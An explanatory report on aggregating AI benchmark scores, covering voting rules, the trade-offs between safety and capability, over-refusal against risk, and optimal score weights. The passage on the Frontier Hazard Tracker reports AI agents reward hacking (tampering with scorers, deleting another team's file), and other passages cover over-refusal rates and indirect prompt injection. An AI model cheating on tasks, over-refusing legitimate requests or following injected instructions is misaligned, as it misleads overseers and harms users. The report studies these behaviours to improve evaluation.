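Arrow's theorem shows that trouble is possible without showing how often it happens. Gordienko and colleagues looked for it in HELM's results on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects. HELM recorded how long each model took and how long its answers were, as well as whether they were right. In formal logic, three models produced these results:

| Model | Accuracy | Time (seconds) | Length (bytes) |
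|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.65 | 0.49 | 1.17 |
| Qwen1.5 | 0.49 | 0.32 | 2.00 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.40 | 0.41 | 1.00 |

If shorter times and shorter answers are better, GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5 on accuracy and length, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5 on accuracy and time, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 on time and length. Whichever model an evaluator ranks first, another model beats it on two of the three metrics.

The group found cycles like this in 51 of the 57 subjects. That figure overstates how common they are, because the group tried every set of three metrics out of six and counted a subject if any set produced a cycle among any three models. In a broader test, with 83 sets of models and 42 sets of metrics, pairwise majority gave a coherent ranking about 94% of the time, against 67% for random rankings. But many of those metric sets contained several versions of accuracy that almost always agree. With one accuracy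 metric and two efficiency metrics, pairwise majority gave a coherent ranking 81% of the time.

The group also tested the Borda count. For each subject, they ranked the 15 most accurate models by their average place on accuracy, time and length, then added one more model. In 44 subjects, this reversed the order of at least two of the original models. In high school world history, the added model was Llama-2, which was less accurate than all 15. It was faster than Claude 3 Opus but slower than GPT-3.5, so it lowered Claude's place on time but not GPT-3.5's. Claude fell from third to fifth overall, and GPT-3.5 moved above it.

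In *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, Zhang and Hardt (2024) measured how bad such flips can get. For eleven benchmarks that rank by win rate, they kept the top fifth of the models and searched for the set of weaker models that would change the order of the top models most if added back. In more than half of the benchmarks, some top model could move by at least half the length of the ranking. This is a worst case, since people don't normally choose entrants to disrupt the ranking as much as possible.

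They also found that the more a benchmark's tests differ in how they rank models, the less stable its overall ranking is. The link was even stronger in benchmarks that average scores, with a correlation of 0.96 by one measure. For those benchmarks, however, the supposedly irrelevant change was to replace some of a test's correct answers with random ones. This is relevant to an average, because it shrinks the gaps between models on that test and so lowers the test's effective weight. The finding still raises a concern about an index that mixes safety with capability, because the reason to include both is that they rank models differently.

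Some voting rules produce rankings that change less when new systems are added. Rofin and colleagues started with two random systems from GLUE, a language-understanding benchmark, and added the others one at a time. The additions changed the ranking about eight times on average under the Borda count and fewer than three times under the Copeland rule, which takes the number of rivals a system beats by pairwise majority and subtracts the number that beat it. But Copeland left six systems tied, while Borda left none. Plurality, which counts only first places, left 25 of 30 tied.

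### When majority voting is coherent

Universal domain is the condition that benchmarks can most easily do without, because real metrics don't produce every possible combination of rankings. Gordienko and colleagues concentrate on one helpful pattern, single-peaked rankings. Rankings are single-peaked if an evaluator can line the models up so that each metric's ranking has one model at the top and places the others lower the further they are from it in either direction. For example, the line might run from small models to large ones, with speed highest at the small end and accuracy highest somewhere towards the large end.

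With three models, this means the one in the middle of the line is not last on any metric. On formal logic questions, each of the three models came last once, so no order makes the rankings single-peaked. On questions about human ageing, one version of GPT-4 was the most accurate, GPT-3.5 was the fastest, and another version of GPT-4 gave the shortest answers. This second version of GPT-4 ranked second on the other two metrics. With it in the middle, the rankings are single-peaked, and it beats each of the others on two metrics out of three.

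The economist Duncan Black showed in 1948 why this pattern rules out cycles. Each metric's top-ranked model has a position on the line, and with an odd number of metrics, one of these positions is the median. The model there beats any model to its left, because the median metric and all those whose top-ranked models are further right rank it higher, and together they form a majority. The same reasoning applies to models on its right. If the evaluator removes the winner, the remaining rankings are still single-peaked, so the same argument gives a second place, then a third, and so on.

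The group tested 3,486 settings, each combining a set of models with a set of metrics. In 1,426 of them (41%), the rankings were single-peaked on all 57 subjects. The share was 99% when every metric was a version of accuracy and 33% when the metrics included time or length. The pattern is therefore most reliable when the metrics nearly repeat one another, in which case an evaluator hardly needs a vote to combine them.

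Majority voting can still work when results are not single-peaked. The group compared seven classifiers on OpenML, a collection of 80 datasets, and none of the datasets was single-peaked. But pairwise majority gave a coherent ranking on 40 of them, and on 61 one classifier beat all the others. When no model beats all the others, the group suggests that users choose by their own priorities from a shortlist, the smallest set in which every model beats every model outside it.

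None of these metrics measured safety, but a straight trade-off between safety and capability is single-peaked, as with the three earlier models, A (capability 0.98, safety 0.50), B (0.74 and 0.72) and C (0.50 and 0.90). If every capability test ranks them A, B, C and every safety test ranks them C, B, A, then B is never last and majority voting will not cycle. But the result follows the median metric's ranking, and if most of the metrics measure capability, the median metric is a capability test.

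### Safety in the minority

With one capability metric and one safety metric, A, B and C tie under all three voting rules. Adding a second capability test that ranks them in the same order as the first gives A a majority over both B and C, although A carries out half of the harmful requests. A would win by the same margin if it carried out all of them, because it would still rank last on safety.

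B does no better than it did under some weighted averages. With $k$ capability tests and $s$ safety tests, the Borda count gives A $2k$ points, B $k+s$ and C $2s$. B's total is always halfway between the other two, so B can tie for first but never win outright.

When metrics vote, a single safety metric has little influence, even between models of equal capability. Suppose ten capability tests and one safety test each get one vote, and each capability test is independently equally likely to favour either of two models. The safety test changes the outcome only when the capability tests split five to five, which happens about 25% of the time. Real capability tests tend to agree, so even splits are rarer than that. If the index averaged scores instead, a large enough gap in safety could decide the ranking despite a weight of one eleventh.

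The number of votes also depends on how the evaluator divides up the tests. With two safety tests and two capability tests, A and C tie. If the evaluator splits the coding test into one for Python and one for web pages, A wins three to two, although neither model has changed. Gordienko and colleagues point out that an evaluator can give a metric more weight by repeating its ballot. Splitting a test has much the same effect without anyone announcing the extra weight. MMLU could count as 57 votes, one for each subject, compared with one for HarmBench.

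Rofin and colleagues address this by making the tests in a group share one vote, so splitting a test gains nothing. But if safety and capability are the only two groups, and the tests within each agree, every comparison is a tie unless one model is ahead on both. If the evaluator breaks these ties by giving safety 51% of the vote, safety decides every comparison, and at 49% capability does. A weighted average lets the evaluator give each group partial influence instead.

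The Threshold rule, one of the eight in *Vote'n'Rank*, comes close to a veto. It favours the model that is last on the fewest metrics, and higher places are used only to break ties. Of the models in the first table, it ranks E first, because E is never last, while D is last twice and F three times. However, a ranking always puts some model first and some model last, even when all of them are safe or all are dangerous. It doesn't show which models reached 0.80, so an evaluator who wants a floor has to apply it before the vote.

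### Harder to game, but blind to severity

The strongest argument for voting may be that it makes some kinds of cheating harder. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues, 2026) studies developers who train a model on a benchmark's own questions. It treats each task as a voter, and training on that task as a bribe that moves the developer's model to the top of the voter's ballot. It then calculates how many tasks a developer would have to train on for its model to rank first overall. The table gives the median of that number across all models on each benchmark.

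| Rule | MMLU (57 subjects, 22 models) | BIG-Bench Hard (24 tasks, 4,507 models) |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 16 | 13 |
| Median score | 23 | 12 |
| Pairwise majority | 29 | 12 |
| Mean win rate | 44.5 | 22 |

The calculation favors cheating by assuming that training on a task produces a perfect score there and does no harm elsewhere. If scores are averaged, a few huge gains can then make up for mediocre results on everything else. With mean win rate, the gain on any one task is limited by the number of rivals the model overtakes, so cheating has to cover most of the benchmark to work.

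Strong models can reach the top by training on fewer tasks. On MMLU, about 14% of models could do so with five subjects or fewer when scores are averaged, compared with 5% under mean win rate. The group also proves that finding the smallest set of tasks a model must train on to reach the top is computationally hard in general under the Borda count. This offers little protection in practice, since they found exact answers for both benchmarks with standard software.

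The cap on what a developer can gain from one task also limits what it can lose. If a model's refusal rate falls from 95% to zero and no rival lies in between, its rank and total score stay the same. This is tolerable for coding tests, where the worst outcome is useless code. On a test about nerve agents, the size of the fall matters, but the ranking doesn't record it.

### Why HELM returned to averages

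HELM has since stopped using mean win rate on newer leaderboards. Liang and colleagues had admitted from the start that a win rate means nothing by itself, because it depends on which other models are compared. According to Gordienko and colleagues, HELM Capabilities switched to the mean score in 2025 for that reason, and because small variations in scores could shift the win rate.

HELM Long Context, which Stanford CRFM published in September 2025, tested eleven models on five tasks with very long inputs and ranked them by mean score. The win rates below come from the same results and count a tie as half a win.

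| Model | Mean score | Place | Mean win rate | Place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.588 | 1 | 0.92 | 1 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.530 | 2 | 0.65 | 5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.527 | 3 | 0.70 | 3 |
| Palmyra X5 | 0.525 | 4 | 0.67 | 4 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.519 | 5 | 0.72 | 2 |

Maverick and GPT-4.1 mini change places, partly because of the sensitivity that worried HELM's designers. On one task, which asks a model to find a passage in a long conversation, four of these models scored between 0.208 and 0.216, so a difference of 0.008 on a 100-item test separates them by three places in the ranking.

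Switching from win rates to average scores made HELM's results independent of the pool of models, but it brought back the problem of unlike scales that had led HELM to use win rates. Scores for summarising novels all fell between 0.11 and 0.18, because the metric for that task gives every model a low score, while scores on multiple-choice questions ran from 0.72 to 0.97. Summarising has a nominal weight of 20%, but its effective weight, calculated from the spread of scores, is about 6%. Llama 4 Scout scored highest of the eleven models on summarising but came eighth overall.

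Stanford CRFM's *HELM Arabic* (2025) also reports mean scores across seven benchmarks, one of which is a safety test. A large enough safety failure can drop a model out of first place. In a majority vote, that failure would count as one vote in seven, whatever its size. HELM has been in maintenance mode since June 2026, according to Stanford CRFM's *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models (HELM)*, so its use of mean scores may not change.

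### What comparable scores would allow

Arrow's theorem applies only to rules that use rankings alone, and the economist Amartya Sen stressed that the impossibility depends on this restriction. If evaluators can compare amounts across metrics, they can use weighted sums, which escape the theorem because they also use the distances between scores. A weighted average on fixed scales gives a coherent ranking, places one model above another when every metric does, and compares two models without regard to a third. No single metric determines the ranking by itself if every metric has some influence.

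A weighted sum assumes that a rise in refusals from 0.5 to 0.6 is worth the same as a rise from 0.8 to 0.9, and that both are worth a fixed number of points on the coding test. Unlike the geometric mean, it doesn't need a meaningful zero on each scale. Taking the worse of the two results instead assumes that 0.72 on safety really is worse than 0.74 on capability.

Zhang and Hardt report the long-standing objection that any common scale is arbitrary. They add that even when scores look alike, a point may be easier to gain on one task than on another, so an average rewards progress on the easier task more. The earlier net-benefit calculation provides a unit for frequent, limited harms such as scam emails, so voting on those would discard useful information, but the calculation provides no unit for the rarest and worst harms.

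Voting also sets exchange rates in those cases. Under the Borda count, one place on safety makes up for one place on capability, and the size of a place depends on the other entrants. If ten rivals refuse between 95% and 99% of harmful requests, a model whose refusal rate falls from just above 99% to just below 95% loses ten places on safety and must gain ten on capability to recover. If no rivals are in that range, the same fall doesn't change its rank. An evaluator who can't say how much capability would make up for a safety failure could use voting to combine the capability tests and leave safety out of the vote.

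## The case for publishing no single score

An evaluator who can't defend any exchange rate between safety and capability can publish only a profile of separate results. Defenders of profiles accept that trading one result against another can be reasonable, but they think the person who bears the consequences should make the trade, because that person knows things about the intended use that the evaluator doesn't.

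HELM did not combine its results into one score at first. Its 2022 paper measured accuracy, calibration (whether a model's confidence matches how often it is right), robustness, fairness, bias, toxicity and efficiency, on the same tasks wherever possible. The aim was to keep the other measures from being overlooked and to show the trade-offs between them and accuracy. Two years earlier, Kawin Ethayarajh and Dan Jurafsky had argued in *Utility is in the Eye of the User* that a leaderboard ranks models as a consumer who cared only about accuracy would. People who use models also care about size, speed and energy use, and they give these different weights. For example, a clinic that must run everything on one computer may have no use for the top-ranked model.

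### What the mix of test items decides

The same difficulty arises inside a safety score. *Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation* (Reynolds, 2026) considers a score that merges over-refusal with under-refusal, which is complying with requests a model should refuse. The merged score sets how bad one error is compared with the other, and it depends on an assumption about how common unsafe requests are. A permissive model does well if most test items are safe, while a cautious one does well if most are unsafe.

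The results of FORTRESS, the national security benchmark, show how large this effect can be. Knight and colleagues report two scores for each model and don't combine them. Judges answer yes-or-no rubric questions about each reply, and the risk score is the average share they answer with yes. The over-refusal score is the percentage of harmless prompts that the model refuses. One harmful prompt asks for a version of the 1950 Brink's robbery in Boston in which the robbers defeat modern security systems. The matching harmless prompt asks only for an account of the robbery.

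Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a risk score of 14.09 and an over-refusal score of 21.8, while DeepSeek-R1 had 78.05 and 0.06. The 0.06 may be an average over several runs or a misprint, since a single refusal among 500 prompts would be 0.2%. The FORTRESS leaderboard, which adds private prompts, gives DeepSeek-R1 an over-refusal score of 0.49, which is also far below Claude's.

Suppose an evaluator treats both scores as error rates and merges them into one pass rate. If a share $q$ of the test items is harmful, the total is

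$$100 - \bigl[\,q \times \text{risk} + (1-q) \times \text{over-refusal}\,\bigr].$$

The table gives this total for four of the models in the paper.

| Model | Risk | Over-refusal | 1% harmful | 10% harmful | 25% harmful | 50% harmful | 90% harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 78.05 | 0.06 | 99.2 | 92.1 | 80.4 | 60.9 | 29.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.29 | 1.4 | 98.0 | 92.1 | 82.4 | 66.2 | 40.2 |
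| o1 | 21.69 | 5.2 | 94.6 | 93.2 | 90.7 | 86.6 | 80.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14.09 | 21.8 | 78.3 | 79.0 | 80.1 | 82.1 | 85.1 |

DeepSeek-R1 ranks first if fewer than about 8% of the items are harmful, o1 if the share is between 8% and 69%, and Claude if it is higher. At 25%, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude both score about 80, so a reader couldn't tell from the total that DeepSeek-R1 gives attackers most of what they ask for, while Claude refuses more than a fifth of harmless questions.

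Real test sets have a mix of harmless and harmful prompts built in. The version on Stanford AIMS's *OR-Bench* page has 150 harmless prompts that touch on sensitive subjects and 150 toxic ones, so a model that refuses everything and a model that answers everything both score 50%. XSTest, which Stanford AIMS Lab lists with 450 items, has 250 harmless prompts and 200 unsafe ones, so a model that answers everything scores 56% and one that refuses everything scores 44%. These proportions presumably reflect how many prompts the designers wrote rather than a forecast of what users will ask.

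A buyer needs a forecast. Let $\pi$ be the share of harmful requests in actual use, $h$ the damage from answering one, and $r$ the cost of refusing a harmless one. A test set with a share $q$ of harmful items ranks models by expected loss only if

$$\frac{q}{1-q} = \frac{\pi\,h}{(1-\pi)\,r}.$$

The same half-and-half test therefore counts a harmful answer as 999 times as bad as a wrongful refusal if one request in 1,000 is harmful, but only 19 times as bad if one in 20 is. The test's designers may never have considered either number.

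Two buyers can agree about how bad each error is and still need different models. Suppose one runs a public chatbot and expects one harmful request per 1,000. On the FORTRESS figures, o1 is a better choice than DeepSeek-R1 for this buyer if a harmful answer is more than about 91 times as bad as a wrongful refusal, and Claude is better than o1 if it is more than about 2,200 times as bad. The other buyer runs an in-house tool for vetted chemists and expects one harmful request per 100,000, which raises those thresholds to about 9,100 and 218,000. If both think a harmful answer is 5,000 times as bad, the first should choose Claude and the second DeepSeek-R1. No single ranking can serve both buyers, but each can work out the right choice from the two published scores.

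The share of harmful requests also depends on the model. Attackers can choose which model to use, so one known for complying with harmful requests will probably attract more attackers than one known for refusing. An index that assumes the same share for every model then overrates the permissive ones, and publishing the ranking could make this worse.

Even two error rates may be too few. Reynolds recommends separate counts for partial compliance, for steering the user towards something safe, and for refusals that reflect inability. In his pilot test, one small model correctly refused a request, then repeated the dummy secret it was meant to protect while explaining why it had refused. A single pass or fail would hide either the correct refusal or the leak.

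Reynolds also tried language models as graders of the pilot's 54 replies. The grader whose labels for task success matched his most often, 78% of the time, never used the label for partial success, which he had given to 11 replies. It had the best overall figure despite missing a distinction the test was meant to draw. The pilot had only 18 items and three small models, and Reynolds wrote and labelled everything himself, so these cases illustrate what a total can hide but not how often that happens.

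### The Frontier Hazard Tracker

Gray Swan launched the largest recent profile, the Frontier Hazard Tracker, on 1 December 2026. It has 17 benchmarks and 78 model reports. The company sorts its results into nine risk areas: four catastrophic (chemical, biological, harmful manipulation and loss of control) and five general (security, data protection, harmful content, human–AI interaction and bias). The front page gives each result as a separate percentage and shows no overall score. Here are three of the newest reports. Lower figures are better.

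| Model | Chemical safeguards broken | Biological safeguards broken | Reward hacking | Results in the full report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% | 0.8% | 16 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% | 1.1% | 9 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% | 8.0% | 8 |

Reward hacking means cheating to complete a task, for instance by tampering with the program that scores it. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes the test as 25 scenarios with five runs of each variant. In one scenario, an agent told to free up storage deleted a file that another team was still using.

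The models come in the same order on all three of these metrics, so a reader can rank them without weights, but the order changes on other metrics. The seven models that cheat least all come from OpenAI and Anthropic, while Faisal reports that Google's newest models are among the strongest against indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document that an agent reads. Anyone combining these results into one score would have to decide whether cheating or following injected instructions is worse, a comparison that a company doesn't need if its agents never read outside content.

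These results are also hard to add together because their units differ. The chemical figure is per attack attempt, the reward-hacking figure is a share of runs, and the prompt-injection figure that Faisal quotes for NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, 94.3%, covers 15 attempts. Some results are missing too. Gray Swan has tested 54 models on chemical safeguards but only 20 on reward hacking, and GPT-6.2 Astra has twice as many results as Gemini 4 Neon. Anyone building an index would have to estimate the missing results or average different tests for different models, whereas a profile can leave those cells empty.

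But even without a total, the tracker gives some results more prominence than others. Its front page shows three results per model out of as many as 16. For Gemini 4 Neon, these are the two results on weapons safeguards and the one on reward hacking. For Gemini 4 Hydrogen, they are reward hacking, sycophancy and dark patterns (manipulative design). A hurried reader will compare what is on the front page, so choosing those three has much the same effect as giving them more weight in a score.

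### Readers make their own totals

Within a day or two, journalists had reduced the tracker's results to a verdict. Whitehead (2026), in *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, said in the headline that open models fared worst. Faisal's headline was about cheating, and so was Cawley's (2026) in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, which seems to cover the same results. Each headline in effect gives all the weight to one comparison.

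Whitehead's verdict doesn't fit the reward-hacking results. According to Faisal, the four open-weight models cheated in between 16.6% and 44.1% of scenarios. Two models outside that group, xAI's Grok 4.7 and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, cheated more often, at 50.9% and 62.8%. A defender of profiles can point out that anyone can catch the mistake because Gray Swan publishes the separate results, but few readers of a headline will look them up.

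Publishers also reduce their own profiles of separate scores to a single ranking. Knight and colleagues sort the FORTRESS leaderboard by risk alone, which put Claude 3.5 Sonnet first and DeepSeek-R1 last in the original list of 26 models. Claude also refused the most harmless prompts and DeepSeek-R1 the fewest, so sorting by those refusals instead would have put DeepSeek-R1 first and Claude last.

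The summary on Scale Labs' overview page goes further and omits over-refusal. It shows the three lowest risk scores, which are now 5.78, 8.24 and 9.48. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 12.96 when it led. The improvement could come from models that are better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, or from models that refuse more of everything. Knight and colleagues collected the over-refusal scores to distinguish these cases, but readers can't do so from the summary alone.

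Other people will also combine results that a paper reported separately, as Artificial Analysis did when it included FORTRESS in its Safety Index.

A profile of separate scores also lets developers choose which results to advertise. If 20 equally good models take 17 independent tests, each has a 58% chance of coming first on at least one test by luck. Its developer can truthfully advertise that result and leave out the rest. With a single published total, each model would have only a 5% chance of coming first.

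Amartya Sen gave the best-known defence of a crude total in the *Human Development Report 1999*. He recalled that he had opposed the Human Development Index when Mahbub ul Haq, the Pakistani economist who founded the reports, first wanted one. Sen thought a single number couldn't capture anything as complicated as human development. Ul Haq agreed that the index would be crude, but argued that gross national product was just as crude and everyone used it anyway. He expected people to look respectfully at a set of tables and then go back to GNP because it was convenient, so only another convenient number could displace it. Sen came to think that ul Haq had been right, and that the index had drawn readers to the detailed tables behind it.

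AI capability already has convenient scores, such as the Intelligence Index. Stanford HAI reports that almost all leading developers publish capability results, while benchmarking for responsible AI isn't keeping up. If safety evaluators publish only tables, buyers will probably remember a capability score instead. This is a serious objection to publishing a profile alone, and one that ul Haq would have recognised.

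Ul Haq's reasoning is a weaker objection to keeping safety and capability apart. It supports publishing a safety number simple enough to quote, but not mixing capability into that number, although his own index did include income. A buyer can remember two numbers, and separate scores prevent a gain in coding from hiding a loss of safety. But to calculate the safety number, the evaluator still has to assume what share of requests are harmful.

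### Letting readers set the weights

An evaluator could also publish the separate results with a tool that lets readers choose how much each one counts. The OECD's Better Life Index has done this for countries since 2011, letting visitors weight housing, income, health and other topics. The European dashboard for AI risk evidence has a similar setting for the balance between safety and capability.

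A more modest option is to publish the component scores beside the overall score. The Alignment Index on EuroSafeAI's *Research Output* page grades each model on an equal-weight average, shows the component scores next to the grade and lets readers sort by any column. GPT-5.3 Chat's components are 49, 99 and 65, which average 71, a B or "Good". On the same scale, 49 would be a D or "Poor". Readers who care about that component can see the low score, which they would miss if the index published only the letter grade.

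Even with sliders, the evaluator still chooses the metrics, their scales and the formula, and most visitors will probably leave the weights wherever the designer put them. Reynolds adds that readers who supply their own values and base rates are putting the test to a new use, which needs its own evidence. Few buyers know what share of their users' requests will be harmful, and guessing one in 1,000 when the truth is one in 100 makes the weight on risk ten times too small. Developers can also adjust the sliders until their own model comes first. Of the four FORTRESS models above, all but Gemini 2.5 Pro come first at some setting.

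The evaluator could deal with part of this by printing the range of harmful-item shares over which each model leads, instead of a default ranking. Among the four FORTRESS models, DeepSeek-R1 leads when less than 8% of the items are harmful, o1 leads from there up to 69%, and Claude leads above that. Listing these ranges takes up little more space than a ranking. A reader who is unsure whether the right share is 20% or 60% can also see that the uncertainty doesn't matter, because o1 leads throughout that range.

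The earlier argument for floors also applies to reader-set weights, because much of the harm falls on strangers. Buyers can best judge how much speed, price and over-refusal matter to them, because they bear the consequences of a bad choice. But a bank's programmers lose nothing by setting the weight on biological misuse to zero. For such harms, an evaluator can set a floor and let readers weigh everything else among the models that pass.

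## How a published score steers a developer's effort

The earlier comparisons ranked finished models. Developers can also plan their next model around a published formula, so a formula that ranks current models sensibly may still encourage developers to build worse ones next year.

Economists met this problem first in the design of pay. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, asked how an employer should reward a worker who has several tasks, some of them hard to measure. Their leading example is a proposal to pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder. Opponents expected them to drill the basic skills that the tests cover and to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and good writing. Both could be right, because a bonus directs attention as well as encouraging effort. (In 1989 a teacher in South Carolina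 was caught giving her geography classes the answers to a statewide test.)

The worker in the model spends each hour on whichever task pays more for that extra hour. If only one of two tasks earns a bonus, the worker spends no time on the other, however much the employer cares about it. Holmstrom and Milgrom apply this to a homeowner who wants a builder to finish on time and take care over details. If the homeowner can measure only lateness, and careless work would make the whole job worthless, the homeowner does best to pay a fixed fee with no bonus for punctuality. This works because the builder in the model will do some work without a bonus and is happy to divide it as the homeowner asks.

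### Deriving the best weights

*Welfare, Improvability, and Variance* (Haupt, Hartenstein and colleagues, 2026) adapts this model to AI benchmarks. An evaluator announces the weights of a linear score (a weighted sum of metrics), and a developer responds. The evaluator tries to choose weights that produce the best response.

Let $a$ list the developer's efforts on different activities, such as initial training, fine-tuning on worked examples and reinforcement learning. The results on the metrics are

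$$y = Aa + \varepsilon,$$

where the matrix $A$ gives the effect of each activity on each metric and $\varepsilon$ is random noise with covariance matrix $\Sigma$. The noise includes luck in the training run as well as luck in the test. Effort costs $\tfrac12 a^\top C a$, so each extra unit of an activity costs more than the one before.

The published score is $v^\top y$, where $v$ holds the weights. The developer wants a high score but dislikes risk, to a degree that $r$ measures. It therefore maximises the expected score minus the cost of effort and a penalty for uncertainty:

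$$v^\top A a - \tfrac12 a^\top C a - \tfrac r2 v^\top \Sigma v.$$

Effort doesn't affect the last term. The developer expands each activity until the next unit costs as much as it adds to the score, which means $Ca = A^\top v$, or $a = C^{-1}A^\top v$. Putting this back into the equation for the results gives

$$\mathbb{E}[y] = A C^{-1} A^\top v = Mv.$$

$M$ is the improvability matrix. Each diagonal entry is the amount a metric rises when its own weight increases by one, and the off-diagonal entries are the side effects on other metrics. The cost of the effort is $\tfrac12 v^\top M v$.

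Society values the metrics according to its own weights $w$. The evaluator chooses $v$ to maximise the total surplus, which is the social value of the improvements minus the costs of effort and risk:

$$W(v) = w^\top M v - \tfrac12 v^\top M v - \tfrac r2 v^\top \Sigma v.$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives $Mw - Mv - r\Sigma v = 0$, so the best weights are

$$v^* = (M + r\Sigma)^{-1} M w.$$

If there is no noise, or the developer doesn't mind risk, then $v^* = w$, and the score should weigh each metric exactly as society does. If there is noise, the developer dislikes risk, and the metrics don't affect one another, a metric with improvability $\lambda$ and noise $\sigma$ should get only the fraction $\lambda/(\lambda + r\sigma)$ of its social weight.

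In the model, the size of the weights matters as well as their ratio, because a point of score is itself a payoff. The publisher of a real index controls only the ratio. Customers and investors decide how much a point is worth to the developer.

### When safety is harder to measure

Suppose society values capability and safety equally, with a weight of 1 on each. Capability has an improvability of 4 and noise of 1, safety has an improvability of 1 and noise of 4, and $r$ is 1. The formula gives capability a weight of $4/(4+1) = 0.8$ and safety a weight of $1/(1+4) = 0.2$. The improvements are worth 3.4, and subtracting 1.3 for effort and 0.4 for risk leaves a surplus of 1.7.

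| Capability weight | Safety weight | Rise in capability | Rise in safety | Total surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 | 0.5 | 1.25 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 3.2 | 0.2 | 1.70 |
| 0.8 | 0 | 3.2 | 0 | 1.60 |

Equal weights of 1 produce no surplus, partly because they reward both metrics too strongly. The largest surplus that equal weights can produce is 1.25, when each weight is 0.5.

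Under the optimal weights, a quarter of a point of capability makes up for a lost point of safety, although society values the two equally. Dropping safety from the score would reduce the surplus by only 0.1. Safety's weight is low largely because its metric is noisy. If that metric were as precise as the capability metric, with noise of 1, safety's weight would be 0.5, and with no noise it would be 1. A linear score should therefore give safety less weight when safety is harder to measure.

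Safety deserves no less effort when it is hard to measure, but the best linear score then produces less of it. With perfect measurement the best score would raise safety by 1, and with noise of 4 it raises safety by 0.2. That fraction stays at one fifth however much society values safety. If a point of safety were worth 100 instead of 1, the best weight would be 20, and safety would rise by 20 instead of the 100 possible with perfect measurement. A linear score with a noisy safety metric therefore leaves most of the worthwhile safety work undone, and the evaluator can't fix this by raising the weight further, because the added risk would outweigh the benefit of the added safety. This weakens the case for a linear score most for rare, grave failures, which are the hardest to measure.

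The argument depends on the developer's dislike of risk. If the developer were indifferent to risk ($r = 0$), the best weights would be 1 and 1 and the noise wouldn't matter. Haupt and colleagues justify assuming risk aversion on the grounds that training runs are unpredictable, though a company with tens of billions in revenue might not be much concerned by one disappointing benchmark result. Holmstrom and Milgrom note, however, that bad measurement can do harm even without risk aversion, for instance when a worker can waste effort manipulating the measure.

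Manipulation also casts doubt on the assumption that safety metrics are hard to improve. A refusal rate may be among the easiest metrics to raise, because a developer can train a model to refuse more of everything. If its improvability were 16, the formula would give it a weight of 0.8 despite the noise. *Optimal Rating Design under Moral Hazard* (2020) separates productive effort from window dressing, which raises the measured result but not what people value. The formula for $v^*$ doesn't make this distinction because it assumes that society values the metric itself, but a metric that is easy to improve should get a high weight only if raising it also improves what people value.

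### When work on capability harms safety

In the first example, work on capability did nothing to safety. The more worrying case has

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & -1 \\ -1 & 1 \end{pmatrix},$$

with capability first. The −1 could mean that training for one metric damages the other, or that the two kinds of work compete for the same staff and computing power. Multiplying $M$ by the weights gives

$$\Delta C = 4v_C - v_S, \qquad \Delta S = v_S - v_C.$$

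The change in safety is the safety weight minus the capability weight. Under a score with a weight of 1 on capability and none on safety, capability rises by 4 and safety falls by 1. A small weight on safety doesn't prevent the fall. With weights of 0.8 on capability and 0.2 on safety, which were best in the first example, safety still falls by 0.6.

If the noise, risk aversion and social weights stay as they were, the best weights are now 0.625 and 0.125. Capability rises by about 2.4 and safety falls by 0.5, even though the evaluator chose the weights to serve society's interests. Without noise, the best weights would be equal and safety wouldn't change, so the whole fall is due to noise. The best linear score would keep safety from falling only if society valued a point of safety at least 2.5 times as much as a point of capability.

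In the same example, suppose nobody can measure safety, so its weight has to be 0. The best capability weight is then 0.6, and it falls as society values safety more. Once a point of safety is worth four points of capability, the best capability weight is also 0, which matches the builder's fixed fee. If safety is worth more than that, an evaluator would want to penalise capability.

### An audit of real test items

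Haupt and colleagues looked for the three parts of their formula (social value, improvability and noise) in OLMES, a standard collection of multiple-choice tests for language models. OLMES includes mathematics problems, tests of common sense and the exam questions from MMLU.

For social value, they used a survey in which 1,500 workers said which of their tasks they would like AI to take over and where they wanted people to stay involved. They then used a language model, checked against two human annotators, to match test items to types of work. For improvability, they used a family of 4-billion-parameter models whose makers had separately varied the amounts of initial training, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and put a dollar cost on each. For noise, they compared eight versions of a much smaller model that differed only in the random seed, which sets details such as the order of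 the training data.

The items differed widely in how well they matched what workers want, how much they cost to improve, and how noisy they were. Only 6% of the matches, when weighted by importance, were to types of work where workers welcomed AI both as a replacement and as an assistant. For each of the 52 mathematics items, at least one general-knowledge item scored at least as high on both measures of what workers want and higher on at least one. Fine-tuning was the cheapest way to improve half of the items, at a median cost of $8,500. For another 14%, the cheapest way was initial training, at a median cost of $250,000. A plain average therefore gives a developer a reason to work on the items that fine-tuning can improve. HellaSwag, whose wrong answers were designed to fool weak models, was about three times as noisy as MMLU after an adjustment for difficulty.

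The audit does not establish how much weight safety should get, because its tests all measure capability. Haupt and colleagues acknowledge that workers' preferences omit the interests of consumers, students and scientists, as well as "safety externalities", meaning harm to people outside the transaction. They also do not calculate optimal weights, and their models are far smaller than the ones companies now sell. Still, the audit gives good reason to doubt that equal weights are a neutral default. Extending it to safety would require estimating the damage from each kind of failure.

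### Better tests, separate scores or floors

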